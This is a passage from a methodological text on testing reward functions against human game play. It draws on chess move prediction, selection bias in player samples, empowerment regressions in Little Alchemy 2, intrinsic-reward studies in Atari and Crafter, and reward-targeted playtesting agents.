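Later work kept the approach but changed the details. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest version of Maia on positions that other researchers had filtered. They had removed everything in a game after either player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, including moves by an opponent with plenty of time. *Chessformer* describes the opening filter as removing the first 10 moves, while *UniMaia* (2026) gives the usual cut as 10 ply, or five moves by each player. Anyone who copies such a rule should check the code or the data.

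The time filter removes a lot of play. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, compared the new Maia with their own model, which receives both players' clocks as inputs. They loosened the filters step by step:

| Positions included | Number | Lead of the clock-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz games with Maia's filters | 515,927 | 0.42 points |
| All positions from blitz games | 721,907 | 0.56 points |
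| All positions, including faster and slower games | 1,485,359 | 1.34 points |

The clock-aware model's lead is the difference between the two models in the percentage of human moves predicted correctly. The filters remove 29% of the blitz positions, and the lead is three times as large on the full set as on the filtered one. The models differ in more than their access to the clock, but the clock explains most of the lead when players have the least time left. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the clock-aware model led by 4.9 percentage points, and giving it clock readings from other positions reduced that lead by 4.3 points.

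Players also make worse moves when time is short. Dziwniel and Lu measured move quality in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The average human move was 60 centipawns worse than the best one when players had more than half their time left, and 136 worse when they had less than 5%. A model that wasn't given the clock learned to play at a level in between, so it played worse than humans with plenty of time and better than humans with little time.

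These moves aren't random, though. *Otter* (2026), another chess model, predicted 2.38 percentage points more of the human moves when it received the game's format and the clock, and the improvement held in all 11 rating groups. The paper also cites Carow and Witzig, who found that professionals prefer less risky moves under time pressure. The clock may therefore change which risks players accept as well as how many mistakes they make.

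Whether to use a time filter therefore depends on which claim the investigator is testing. An investigator has good reason to leave out moves made in two seconds when testing the choice claim, but should keep them when testing the behaviour claim, because people play them. Reporting results separately for different amounts of remaining time serves both tests.

AlphaGo's developers had a different reason to be selective. The network that estimates the chance of winning overfitted when trained on many positions from one game, because neighbouring positions are nearly identical and have the same winner. They therefore trained it on 30 million positions, each of which came from a separate game that the program played against itself, according to the online explainer *AlphaGo*. The network that predicts human moves also learned from 30 million positions, which came from the KGS Go server, according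 to Silver (2016). Those positions were drawn from about 160,000 games, or nearly 190 per game.

The reasoning behind that rule also applies to human situations, though the rule doesn't select them. A player who decides to collect coins may make 50 choices that all follow from that decision. Counting them as 50 pieces of evidence exaggerates how much we know about her, so an investigator should either take one situation per run or allow for the correlation when calculating standard errors.

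### Who gets into the sample

Players who quit can distort even a complete record. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 players on level A always take the safe route, 300 always take the risky one, and anyone who fails has a 50% chance of quitting for good. Safe players then quit after 5% of their runs and risky players after 20%. Among those who start a tenth run, 92% take the safe route, although no player has switched routes. An investigator who studied only these players and assumed β = 4.71 would estimate that a coin is worth −0.035 of a finish, which would imply that players dislike coins.

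Using only first runs avoids this bias because nobody has quit yet, but players know least about the odds on their first run. The investigator can also give the agents a quitting rule, as Roohi and colleagues did with their simulated population, and then compare agents with people on the same run number.

Clips that players chose to save are worse, because players usually decide whether to save a run based on how it ended. Suppose players save one in ten of their successful risky runs, one in a hundred of their successful safe runs and none of their failures. Then only 26% of the clips would show the safe route, the average would be 6.4 coins, and every saved run would reach the exit. If we knew how often players save each kind of run, we could give the safe clips more weight, but weighting can't account for failures that nobody saved. Videos that people upload to the internet may have the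 same problem.

Researchers sometimes select runs on purpose. Jelley and colleagues' first agent imitated all the recorded players. It reached one of three jumppads in 56% of 1,000 episodes and favoured the middle one, as people do. To make the agent more reliable, they trained it further on 300 successful runs, 100 for each jumppad. It then reached a jumppad 89% of the time and used the three more evenly. Those 300 runs would be misleading as a sample of human play, because they leave out people's failures and hide their preference for the middle jumppad.

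Samples of top players raise a related problem, and a recent benchmark shows how large the effect can be. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text-based games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, usually for five episodes and for ten in the hardest games. For each game, the researchers selected the one, three and five players with the highest single scores. They scaled the scores so that 100 is a reference value, which in most of the games is the best possible score:

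| Group | Highest score | Average over all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Top player in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Top three | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Top five | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| All eligible players | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) | 81.8 | 62.3 |

The top human players beat the best agent on highest score, but the average player scored lower than every agent setup except one. The top players' score of 84.3 combines more than one person's results, because the researchers chose the top player separately for each game. Luck also helps raise the top score. If 25 equally good players differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score about two standard deviations above the average. The agents didn't have this advantage, because Li and colleagues averaged each agent's highest scores over three attempts instead of keeping the best attempt.

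The top scores therefore show roughly what people can achieve in these games, not how they usually play. They are also weak evidence of what people want from a game, because the researchers offered extra pay for the highest scores. Students who gave up before finishing their first episode are missing, because every record had to include a complete one.

Li and colleagues also compared the top three players with six agents. After a drop in score, the humans reached a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, or 33%, compared with 22% for the agents. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to change strategy, but warn that repeated observations of the same player are not independent. Even if the observations were independent, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Selecting players by their highest score also favours those who happened to recover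 from a setback, which is the behaviour the comparison was meant to measure.

A sample of experts can still be useful for testing a reward, because experts make fewer mistakes and so their choices follow their aims more closely. But people who become experts may have different aims from casual players.

### What an average hides

Even with a representative sample, the 70% safe share on level A could mean that every player mixes the two routes or that each sticks to one. Records that identify the player can distinguish these cases. If every player has a 70% chance of taking the safe route on each run, the number of safe runs out of ten has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 1.4 across players, and about 28 of the 1,000 players take the safe route every time. If players never switch, the standard deviation is 4.6, and 700 take it every time.

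The two cases also differ in how precisely the data determine the overall share. Its standard error is 0.005 if everyone mixes and 0.014 if nobody switches, because ten identical runs by one player contain no more information than one. In general, if each player makes m runs and the correlation between runs by the same player is ρ, the variance is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent runs. With ten runs, even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles it.

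Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each player, not each run, as an independent observation. On level A, the investigator calculates each player's share of safe runs. The standard error is the standard deviation of these shares divided by the square root of the number of players. For more complicated statistics, the investigator can resample players, keeping each player's runs together. Dziwniel and Lu cluster by game when they compare chess models, because positions within a game are correlated, but this still treats two games by the same player as independent.

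Pooling players who value coins differently can also mislead us about the reward. Suppose coins are worth nothing to 700 players and 0.1 of a finish to the other 300, and everyone nearly always takes the route they value more. On level A, about 70% of players would take the safe route. The average value of a coin is 0.03, but an agent with that value that chose as consistently as the players would nearly always take the safe route, which is the wrong choice for 300 of them.

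The mixture predicts that almost everyone will take the safe route in level B, because its 4 coins are too few to tempt even the players who like coins. Of the three explanations in which all players share one reward, only the one with w = 0.04 predicts anything close to that.

Some players who never switch may be repeating their first choice out of habit rather than acting on a strong preference. Level B also helps here, because the 300 risky players should switch to the safe route if they like coins, but stay on the risky one if they are acting out of habit.

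### Splitting players by skill and style

Researchers can account for these differences by testing the reward separately in groups of similar players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate version of Maia for each of their nine rating ranges, and each version predicted moves best for players rated close to those it was trained on. But the versions for players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. Most positions are therefore of little use for distinguishing skill levels, just as most are of little use for testing the reward.

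The measure of skill has to come from data other than the play being compared. If we split the players on level A by completion rate, those who like coins will end up in the weaker group, because players fail more often on the risky route. We might then conclude that weak players want coins, when we had only sorted players by route. A rating from earlier games or a score on a separate level avoids most of this problem.

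Groups also need appropriate weights. Monroe and colleagues resampled their training games so that all skill levels counted equally, although most Lichess games involve players of middling strength. This helps a model meant to work at every level, but an average over such a sample doesn't describe the typical player. Splitting a sample into nine equal groups also reduces precision, making each group's standard error three times as large as the whole sample's.

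Style is harder to measure because no game publishes a rating for it. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, propose a distance that compares what two players do in the same states. Two recordings almost never contain exactly the same screen. Even an image of 8 × 8 pixels with 16 shades has 16⁶⁴ possible versions. They therefore train a neural network to sort screens into a much smaller number of discrete states. The method then has three steps:

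1. Keep only the states that both players visited at least a minimum number of times.
2. In each of these states, measure how far apart the two players' distributions of actions are, using a version of the earth mover's distance.
3. Average the results over the states.

The average can count every shared state equally or give more weight to states that the players visited often. Lin and colleagues found that the weighted version recognised styles better in their experiments, which covered racing games, seven Atari games and both human and computer players. It may not be the better choice for testing a reward, because it can hide differences in situations that are rare but informative. Suppose two players act identically in level A's corridor and have a distance of 0.4 at the fork, the only informative situation on the level. If the corridor is one state and accounts for 199 of every 200 decisions,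 the weighted distance is 0.002, while the unweighted one is 0.2.

The distance also ignores states that only one player reached, and it is undefined if the players share no states. A player who always takes the safe route never shows how she would handle the collapsing platforms. An investigator should therefore use the distance alongside statistics from complete runs. If the network puts two different situations into one state, players may seem to differ in style when they were only responding to different situations. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) extends the method to states at several levels of detail.

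A large distance between two players doesn't by itself mean that they want different things. A beginner and an expert may both want to finish and still act differently in every difficult state. Lin and colleagues also assume that each set of recordings shows a single style, so a player who is cautious in some recordings and reckless in others would appear moderately bold.

An investigator can still use the distance to sort players into groups and then fit a reward to each group. With enough groups, some of the rewards will fit well by chance, so it is safer to form the groups from half of each player's runs and test the rewards on the other half.

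## Scoring human choices under a candidate reward

After selecting situations and players, an investigator can test the choice claim directly on the recorded choices. This takes much less computation than simulation because it doesn't require training an agent for each candidate reward. Researchers have also scored whole recordings this way and compared a reward's ranking of episodes with people's rankings.

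### From recorded play to action values

An action value includes rewards that arrive later, so calculating it seems to require an agent that plays on. One way around this is to use what people did next. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as finishes and coins. For each action a in state s, the investigator averages the later total of each feature over the recorded runs in which players took that action. If these averages are μ₁(s, a), …, μₖ(s, a) and the weights are θ₁, …, θₖ, then

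Q(s, a) = θ₁μ₁(s, a) + … + θₖμₖ(s, a).

The averages need calculating only once, since new weights only require a new weighted sum. On level A, the averages are the finishes and coins per run on each route, so the routes are worth 0.9 + 2w and 0.6 + 8w, as before. The method fails for actions that people rarely took, and it assumes that players would carry on as they usually do, including their mistakes.

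The next step is to compare what a player chose with what she could have chosen. In some games she has thousands of options, but it is enough to compare each choice with one alternative drawn at random. Suppose players follow logit choice, so that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to e^(βV(c)), where V is its value. If we are shown a pair of options and told that one was chosen and the other drawn at random, the probability that c was the chosen one and r the random one is

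1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(c) − V(r)))).

This is the same formula as for the two routes on level A, and it doesn't depend on the number of other options. A logistic regression on the difference in value can therefore estimate β. With several candidate values, the regression estimates a coefficient for each, equal to β times that value's weight in the reward. The coefficients show how much each value matters relative to the others, but they can't show whether players have strong preferences or just choose consistently.

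### Empowerment in Little Alchemy 2

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of regression to data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. There are 720 elements to discover, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game gives no external rewards, so it is well suited to studying intrinsic ones.

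The data cover three weeks in June 2019 and contain 4,691,033 combinations, after the researchers removed repeated attempts. The average player tried 158 combinations and discovered 51 elements, but 16 players tried more than 10,000 combinations each, and another 547 tried more than 1,000. These 563 players, 2% of the total, made at least 15% of the choices.

The researchers compared two intrinsic rewards. The first, uncertainty, favours elements that the player has rarely used. After T attempts, an element used t times has the value √(log T / (t + 1)), and a combination's value is the sum for its two elements. The second is empowerment, measured here as the number of different elements that the combination's result can help create. Clay and life make a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while space and life make an alien, which leads to only one.

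Players don't know the game's full list of recipes, so the researchers needed an estimate of what people would expect. They represented each element's name by a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia text, and trained two neural networks on part of the recipe list. One network predicted whether a combination would work, and the other predicted what it would make. The empowerment value of a combination was then

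V = P(success) × Σ P(e) × E(e),

where P(e) is the probability that the result is element e and E(e) is the number of elements that e is likely to lead to. The researchers used predictions only for combinations that the networks had not seen in training. Even so, the estimates correlated at 0.83 with values from the true recipes, so they may credit players with more knowledge than they have. The researchers report that separate experiments found the predictions to be in line with people's intuitions.

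The researchers paired each recorded choice with a random combination of elements the player had at the time. The regression gave coefficients of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. All else equal, a combination one unit higher on the empowerment scale would be the chosen one in about 59% of pairs. With more than four million choices, almost any effect would be statistically significant, so the effect sizes matter more than the p-values. The uncertainty result is also the weaker of the two because, in their tests on simulated data, the method could not fully distinguish uncertainty-guided exploration from random exploration.

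Two other decisions reflected empowerment. Players, unlike a simulated random player, were more likely to use a new element straight away if it led to many others. They were also more likely to keep playing after creating empowering elements (coefficient 0.41). Recent success in itself had a coefficient of −0.31, so players tended to leave soon after a discovery that led to no other elements. Brändle and colleagues suggest that people like to "end on a high".

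### Other explanations of the same choices

A player who only wants to make something new will avoid combinations that seem unlikely to work. These combinations also have low empowerment values, because the formula multiplies by the probability of success. So she would seem to want empowerment even if she didn't care what her discoveries led to.

Brändle and colleagues dealt with this by matching each combination a player chose with a random alternative that had the same outcome, success or failure, so that success could not explain the choice. Empowerment still had a coefficient of 0.08, which fell to 0.06 when they added how recently the player had used the elements. The drop from 0.38 to 0.08 isn't an exact measure of the share due to success, because the matched analysis used the true recipes instead of the networks' estimates. In a second analysis, they trained a network on the empowerment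 of successful combinations alone and entered the predicted probability of success as a separate variable. The coefficient for empowerment was then 0.12 or 0.13. Both analyses suggest that much of the original effect came from players' wish to succeed, with a smaller preference for results that open up further combinations.

Recency had a coefficient of 1.76, far larger than any other. This is partly because the interface leaves elements in the play area after a failed attempt, which makes them easier to reuse. In a later experiment without a play area, the coefficient was 0.68, but the players and the set of elements were also different, so the interface may not account for the whole drop. Adding recency to the main regression left the coefficient for empowerment almost unchanged at 0.40. But a reward for reusing recent elements would have predicted people's choices very well, even though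 nobody would conclude that this is what people play for.

A harder problem is that the regression compares empowerment with immediate success, whereas players may plan ahead. Suppose a player wants only to discover as many elements as she can before she gets bored. The elements "human" and "alien" each count as one discovery, but "human" makes many later discoveries possible. Making it therefore has a much higher action value under a reward for discoveries, and a player who plans will prefer it. Matching on success doesn't remove this explanation, because it equalises only the immediate reward. The results are good evidence that people consider what an element leads to, but weaker evidence that they value empowerment for its own sake.

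### Removing the meaning from the game

The researchers also built two smaller versions of the game with the same underlying recipes, taken from the original *Little Alchemy*. "Tiny Alchemy" kept the normal names and pictures. In "Tiny Pixels", the pictures were scrambled and elements had names like "Fold", "Vode" and "Phrime". About 100 people played each version, and Brändle and colleagues paid them $0.10 for every element they discovered:

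| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average combinations tried | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements discovered | 89 | 28 |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The effect of empowerment disappeared after the scrambling. It should have survived if it had come from the structure of the recipes or from how the researchers drew alternatives, so it depends on what players know about the things the elements represent.

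Scrambling changed people's beliefs but not what they wanted. Players of Tiny Pixels had the same financial reason to look for productive elements, but they had no way to guess which ones those were. A choice test always measures wants and beliefs together, so a studio that ran the same regression on a game with obscure symbols might wrongly conclude that its players have no interest in opening up new options.

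The payments also bear on the planning explanation. Empowerment was clearly useful for making further discoveries to people who earned money for each one, and they chose empowering combinations at a similar rate to people who played the original game without pay.

*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* suggests that children relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did when playing *Little Alchemy*, and that the gap narrowed with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that the difference came from strategy rather than from different expectations about the elements, which children might have had if, like players of Tiny Pixels, they knew less about what the elements can do. A single reward fitted to players of all ages would miss this difference.

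### When simulation and choices disagree

Brändle and colleagues also let simple agents play *Little Alchemy 2* from the start, running each agent 1,000 times with 200 attempts per run. The empowerment agent discovered more elements than people did, while the uncertainty agent discovered fewer than people and only slightly more than random play. By this statistic alone, neither reward matches human play, but empowerment predicted people's choices better than uncertainty did.

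The main reason is that the simulated empowerment agent knew the true recipes, so it never tried a plausible combination that the game didn't include. The choice regression used the networks' guesses instead, so the two tests used the same reward but assumed different beliefs about the recipes. A fairer simulation would give the agent the same guesses and fit the consistency of its choices to the human data.

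Human performance fell between that of the two agents, and the researchers mention a mixed strategy as a possible explanation. But an agent guided only by empowerment, with imperfect knowledge, could perform at the same level. The number of elements discovered can't distinguish between these explanations, but the choices can at least show that both values help predict what people do.

The same 29,493 players have since become a benchmark for language models. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes an experiment in which several models played *Little Alchemy 2*, with five runs at each of four settings for the randomness of their output, except for o1, which allowed only one setting. The human averages are very precise, so nearly all of the sampling error in the comparison comes from the few runs per model.

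### Scoring recordings of agents in Atari games and Minecraft

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) studied which rewards correlate with human-like play, but they calculated the rewards on recordings of agents rather than on people's choices. They recorded seven agents in each of three Atari games and five in a Minecraft tree-chopping task, for a total of 26 agent-game pairs. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and the others learned from the game's reward, from curiosity or from both. They could then calculate any new reward on the recordings without any further training.

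Besides the game's own reward, they calculated three intrinsic ones. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different images and spreads its time evenly among them. Information gain measures how much the agent's experience reveals about which image follows each action. Empowerment measures how strongly the agent's actions are linked to the next image. This definition differs from the one used for *Little Alchemy 2*.

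To measure similarity to people, the researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four shades. They then divided the number of distinct images that both the agent and people had seen by the number that either had seen:

S = |A ∩ H| / |A ∪ H|,

where A is the agent's set of images and H is the human one. In a second version, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also takes into account how often each image appears. Across the 26 pairs, the correlations with human similarity were:

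| Reward | Overlap of images | Jensen–Shannon version |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Game's own reward | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic rewards over game rewards for designing agents that behave like people. Before accepting this, we should check whether the overlap measure favours agents that see many images, since these agents usually have high input entropy too.

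Suppose an agent sees n new images, and k of them are also in the human record. The overlap S rises if k/(n − k) is greater than S. For an agent with an overlap of 0.5, this means more than a third of the new images must be in the human record. But most agents in the Atari game *Seaquest* had an overlap of about 0.003, so more exploration raised it as long as more than about three in every thousand new images were in the human record. The highest overlap in the study was 0.035. At values this low, the measure can easily favour wide coverage, though it doesn't in general.

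The values are low partly because the human record is small. Each Atari game has about 250,000 human frames, compared with 100 million for each agent. Minecraft has about 460,000 human frames, compared with 12 million for each agent. An agent that has seen five million distinct images can't score above 0.05 in an Atari game, even if it has seen every image in the human record.

Overlap also ignores how often an agent visits each place. On level A, an agent that has tried both routes once has seen everything people see, so its overlap can be perfect even if it takes the risky route in every later run. This matters because the researchers used each agent's entire training history, including its early attempts. The Jensen–Shannon version accounts for frequency, and input entropy's lead over the game's reward is even larger with that measure, so ignoring frequency doesn't explain the result.

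The agent that did nothing is a more serious problem. It saw very few images, earned no reward and had almost no overlap with people, so it sits at the bottom of every measure. In all three Atari games this raises the correlation between entropy and human similarity, and in two of them it also raises the correlation for the game's reward. We can recalculate the correlations for the Atari games from the published values without it:

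| Game | Entropy, all agents | Entropy, without idle agent | Game reward, all agents | Game reward, without idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Entropy still leads in the first two games, but the order reverses in *Montezuma's Revenge*. With only six agents left per game, none of these figures is precise. The 0.96 depends mostly on one agent that earned about four times as much reward as any other and also had the highest overlap. Still, the conclusion changes when we remove an agent that never moves, so it is not a strong basis for choosing a reward.

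Even a reliable correlation could show only that agents with high entropy resemble people more than other agents do, not that people's own choices favour entropy. Matusch and colleagues did not compare actions, because the game sometimes repeated an agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which didn't happen to people. They also note that the human players' instructions are unknown. A player told to get a high score will explore less than one who is free to wander.

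### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, controlled the instructions. They had 24 adults and 51 children play *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. A short video explained the buttons but mentioned no goal, and the screen showed no score. The game seemed too hard for children under eight, so the researchers analysed only the 26 older children who met the other criteria.

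The game contains a hidden tree of achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and mining iron. The researchers used these achievements to measure how well each player explored. They also calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's record. To do this, they reduced each situation to what the player was facing and carrying, and whether her health or supplies had just improved.

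Players who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment, among both adults and children. Information gain showed no such relationship. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that novelty may be a better guide early in exploration, and that control may be a better guide later.

Some of the correlation comes from how the measures are defined. When a player makes a pickaxe, she unlocks an achievement and also enters new situations in which she is carrying it, which tends to raise her entropy. Empowerment is a sum over situations and counts untried actions as giving little control, so it tends to grow as a player tries more things, whatever her reasons. Information gain is an average per action, so it doesn't grow with the amount of play in the same way. This may partly explain why it was the only one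 of the three that didn't correlate with achievements. Lidayan and colleagues offer another reason, which is that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

The study also compares players with each other rather than comparing each choice with its alternatives. A skilled player who wants only to build tools would also have high entropy and empowerment. To test whether people choose actions for their empowerment, an investigator would need to compare the actions players chose in *Crafter* with the others available in the same situations, as in the *Little Alchemy 2* regression. The published data make this possible because they include every action and the complete state of the game at each step.

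The agents add little evidence about which reward people have. The researchers trained 13 copies of each of three agents for a million steps. One agent was rewarded for entropy, one for novelty, and the third had a designed reward for achievements and staying healthy. Adults explored better than the entropy and novelty agents on every score, while the agent with the designed reward came close to adults on the average number of achievements per episode. But the entropy agent ended up with lower entropy than the other two. It was rewarded for a different version of entropy, calculated on features learned by a neural network, and it may also have been poorly trained. Either way, its failure to explore like a person is weak evidence about whether people seek entropy.

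The best-fitting intrinsic reward also differs across the three studies. Information gain came second in the Atari games and Minecraft but failed in *Crafter*. Empowerment was the weakest of the three intrinsic rewards in the Atari and Minecraft study but one of the two that succeeded in *Crafter*. The researchers defined the rewards differently, and they compared agents in one study, players in another and single choices in *Little Alchemy 2*. None of the studies shows that any one intrinsic reward fits human play across games.

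*Crafter* also examined what many players said to themselves during play, using a language model to label remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who spoke enough to include, those who mentioned goals in a larger share of their remarks tended to unlock more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is very small, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that some children were pursuing specific things like meat and wood rather than novelty or control in general. Most of the children had played Minecraft before and may have brought its goals with them.

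### Ranking episodes as people do

People can also judge whole episodes. If they prefer one recording to another, a reward that reflects their preferences should give the first a higher return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's preferences with the reward's over a set of pairs:

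σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Shaping doesn't affect the score if the two episodes in each pair have the same starting conditions.

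In their self-driving car example, the reward is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The human and reward rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

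A ranking can provide information that choices don't. The all-zero reward passes any test of choices, but it ties every pair in a ranking, so P and Q are both zero. If the person's ranking has no ties, the formula is then undefined and the all-zero reward can't pass.

Suppose players on level A rank the four possible results, from best to worst, as finishing with 8 coins, finishing with 2, failing with 8 and failing with 2. A reward that counts only finishes ties two of the six pairs and scores 4/√(6 × 4) ≈ 0.82. Any reward with w between 0 and 1/6 scores 1, including those with w = 0.02 and w = 0.04. The ranking shows that players prefer more coins when the result is otherwise the same, which the 70% safe share couldn't show. But it doesn't show how much of their chance of finishing they would give up for extra coins.

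For that, the investigator needs gambles. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a test based on indifference points. Take three outcomes A, B and C, from worst to best. There is some probability p at which a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. Under a reward with returns G, this probability satisfies

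G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).

In the driving example, 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash, a risk no sensible passenger would accept. The paper converts these probabilities into kilometres driven per collision, which are easier to compare with people's tolerance for risk. The test revealed problems in rewards from two publications, even though those rewards had passed a simpler test of how they ranked crashing and staying parked.

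A designer can also use indifference points to distinguish between the explanations of level A without knowing β. Under logit choice, players split evenly between two routes of equal value, however consistently they choose. The designer could therefore keep the coins fixed and change the risky route's success rate until half the players take it. That rate would be 0.9 − 6w, which is 0.90 for w = 0, 0.78 for w = 0.02 and 0.66 for w = 0.04. Players would have to know the new odds after each change, and their habits from the old version would have to fade before their choices were measured.

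### Whose rankings

A ranking check is only as reliable as its rankings, and so far these have come from very few people. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game in which an agent has to find food and water. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the alignment scores. The researchers had ranked the 12 example episodes behind these scores by how long the agent went without being hungry, the same measure they used to judge the trained agents, but the practitioners believed that an expert had ranked them. The study shows that the score helps people choose a reward when the ranking is right, but it doesn't test the score on real human preferences.

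A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human choices, though from only one person. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and chose the better clip in each pair. Another 11 practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to fit these choices. Agents trained on the final rewards touched the landing pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the alignment score, and 20% if not. With only six practitioners in one group and five in the other, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, although the researchers' one-sided rank test gave p = 0.042.

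Adjusting the weights was slow even with the score, taking over 40 changes per practitioner. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the score that a computer can maximise directly. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, rewards learned this way produced more distinct driving styles than rewards learned with the usual method, based on the Bradley–Terry model.

A studio could collect more rankings by showing pairs of recorded runs to a few thousand players. The clips should differ widely, because if every run takes the same route, the rankings can't reveal a mistake in how the reward scores other routes. In the grid game, scores from 12 varied episodes were close to those from 1,200, but a commercial game has many more ways to play and would probably need more. The studio would also have to ask players which run they would rather have had, not which clip they preferred watching,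 because a player may enjoy watching a spectacular crash that would make her restart the level if it happened to her.

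## Rewards fitted to aggregate human statistics

The tests so far compare a proposed reward function with human play. Game researchers have also built human statistics into the reward and trained an agent to reproduce them. This can produce a useful playtester, but a match on the fitted statistics no longer tests the reward.

### Reward weights as an input

The earliest of these agents, CARI, used no human data. In *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) trained it in an early version of their turn-based tactical game. Its reward is a weighted sum of events, such as stabbing an enemy or winning, and of the average distance between its three heroes. At the start of each episode, the researchers drew new weights at random and gave them to the agent along with the game state. For example, the weight for winning ranged from 0 to 20, and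 the weight for distance from −3.5 to 3.5. After training, a designer can change the agent's style of play by entering different weights.

The researchers compared CARI with seven agents that each had fixed weights, six for extreme styles of play and one for winning alone. Each agent, including CARI, took 15 hours to train, so the seven took 105 hours in total. In 500 games with weights that favour keeping the heroes together, CARI won 72% of the time and the agent specialised for that style won 44%. However, CARI followed the style less closely, with its heroes 4.8 cells apart on average, compared with 3.0 for the specialised agent.

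CARI's designers didn't know which weights would make it play like a person. They suggest training a second model to predict the weights from the metrics of CARI's games. A studio could then enter human metrics to get the weights. This would be a quick form of inverse reinforcement learning, with the usual identification problem that different weights can produce the same play. On level A, an agent that maximises its return takes the safe route for any coin value w below 0.05. A second model trained on values of w drawn evenly between 0 and 0.1 would predict 0.025 for everyone who takes the safe route, because that is the middle of the values that fit.

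Weighted sums also make moderate behaviour hard to produce, because with a fixed weight, a maximising agent can mix the two routes on level A only if they have equal value. CARI could reach 70% only if we drew a weight below 0.05 in 70% of runs, and we would need the human data to know that proportion.

### Human metrics as targets

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, replaced the weights with targets. In CARMI, each target z is relative to the metrics of people who played the same level:

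ψₗ(τ) = (ψ(τ) − μₗ) / σₗ,

where μₗ and σₗ are the mean and standard deviation of the players' metrics on level l. If shots follow a normal distribution, a target of −1.96 means shooting as little as the 2.5% of players who shoot least.

Let dₜ be the distance between the agent's metrics at step t and the target. The agent receives dₜ₋₁ − dₜ at each step, which is positive when it gets closer, and loses a further d_T at the end. Most of the terms cancel, as they do in shaping, and the total is

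(d₀ − d_T) − d_T = d₀ − 2d_T.

The agent can't change its starting distance d₀, so it earns the most by finishing as close to the target as it can.

The targets have to vary between episodes. Suppose coins are the only metric on level A and the target is always the human average of 3.8. The agent would always take the safe route, because its 2 coins are closer to 3.8 than the other route's 8, and would average 2 coins. CARMI's training instead assumes that players' metrics follow a normal distribution and draws targets from it. On level A, this distribution has a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 2.75, so 67% of targets are below 5 coins and lead the agent to take the safe route. The agent completes 80% of its runs and averages 4.0 coins, close to the human figures of 81% and 3.8, although its reward doesn't specify what a coin or a finish is worth.

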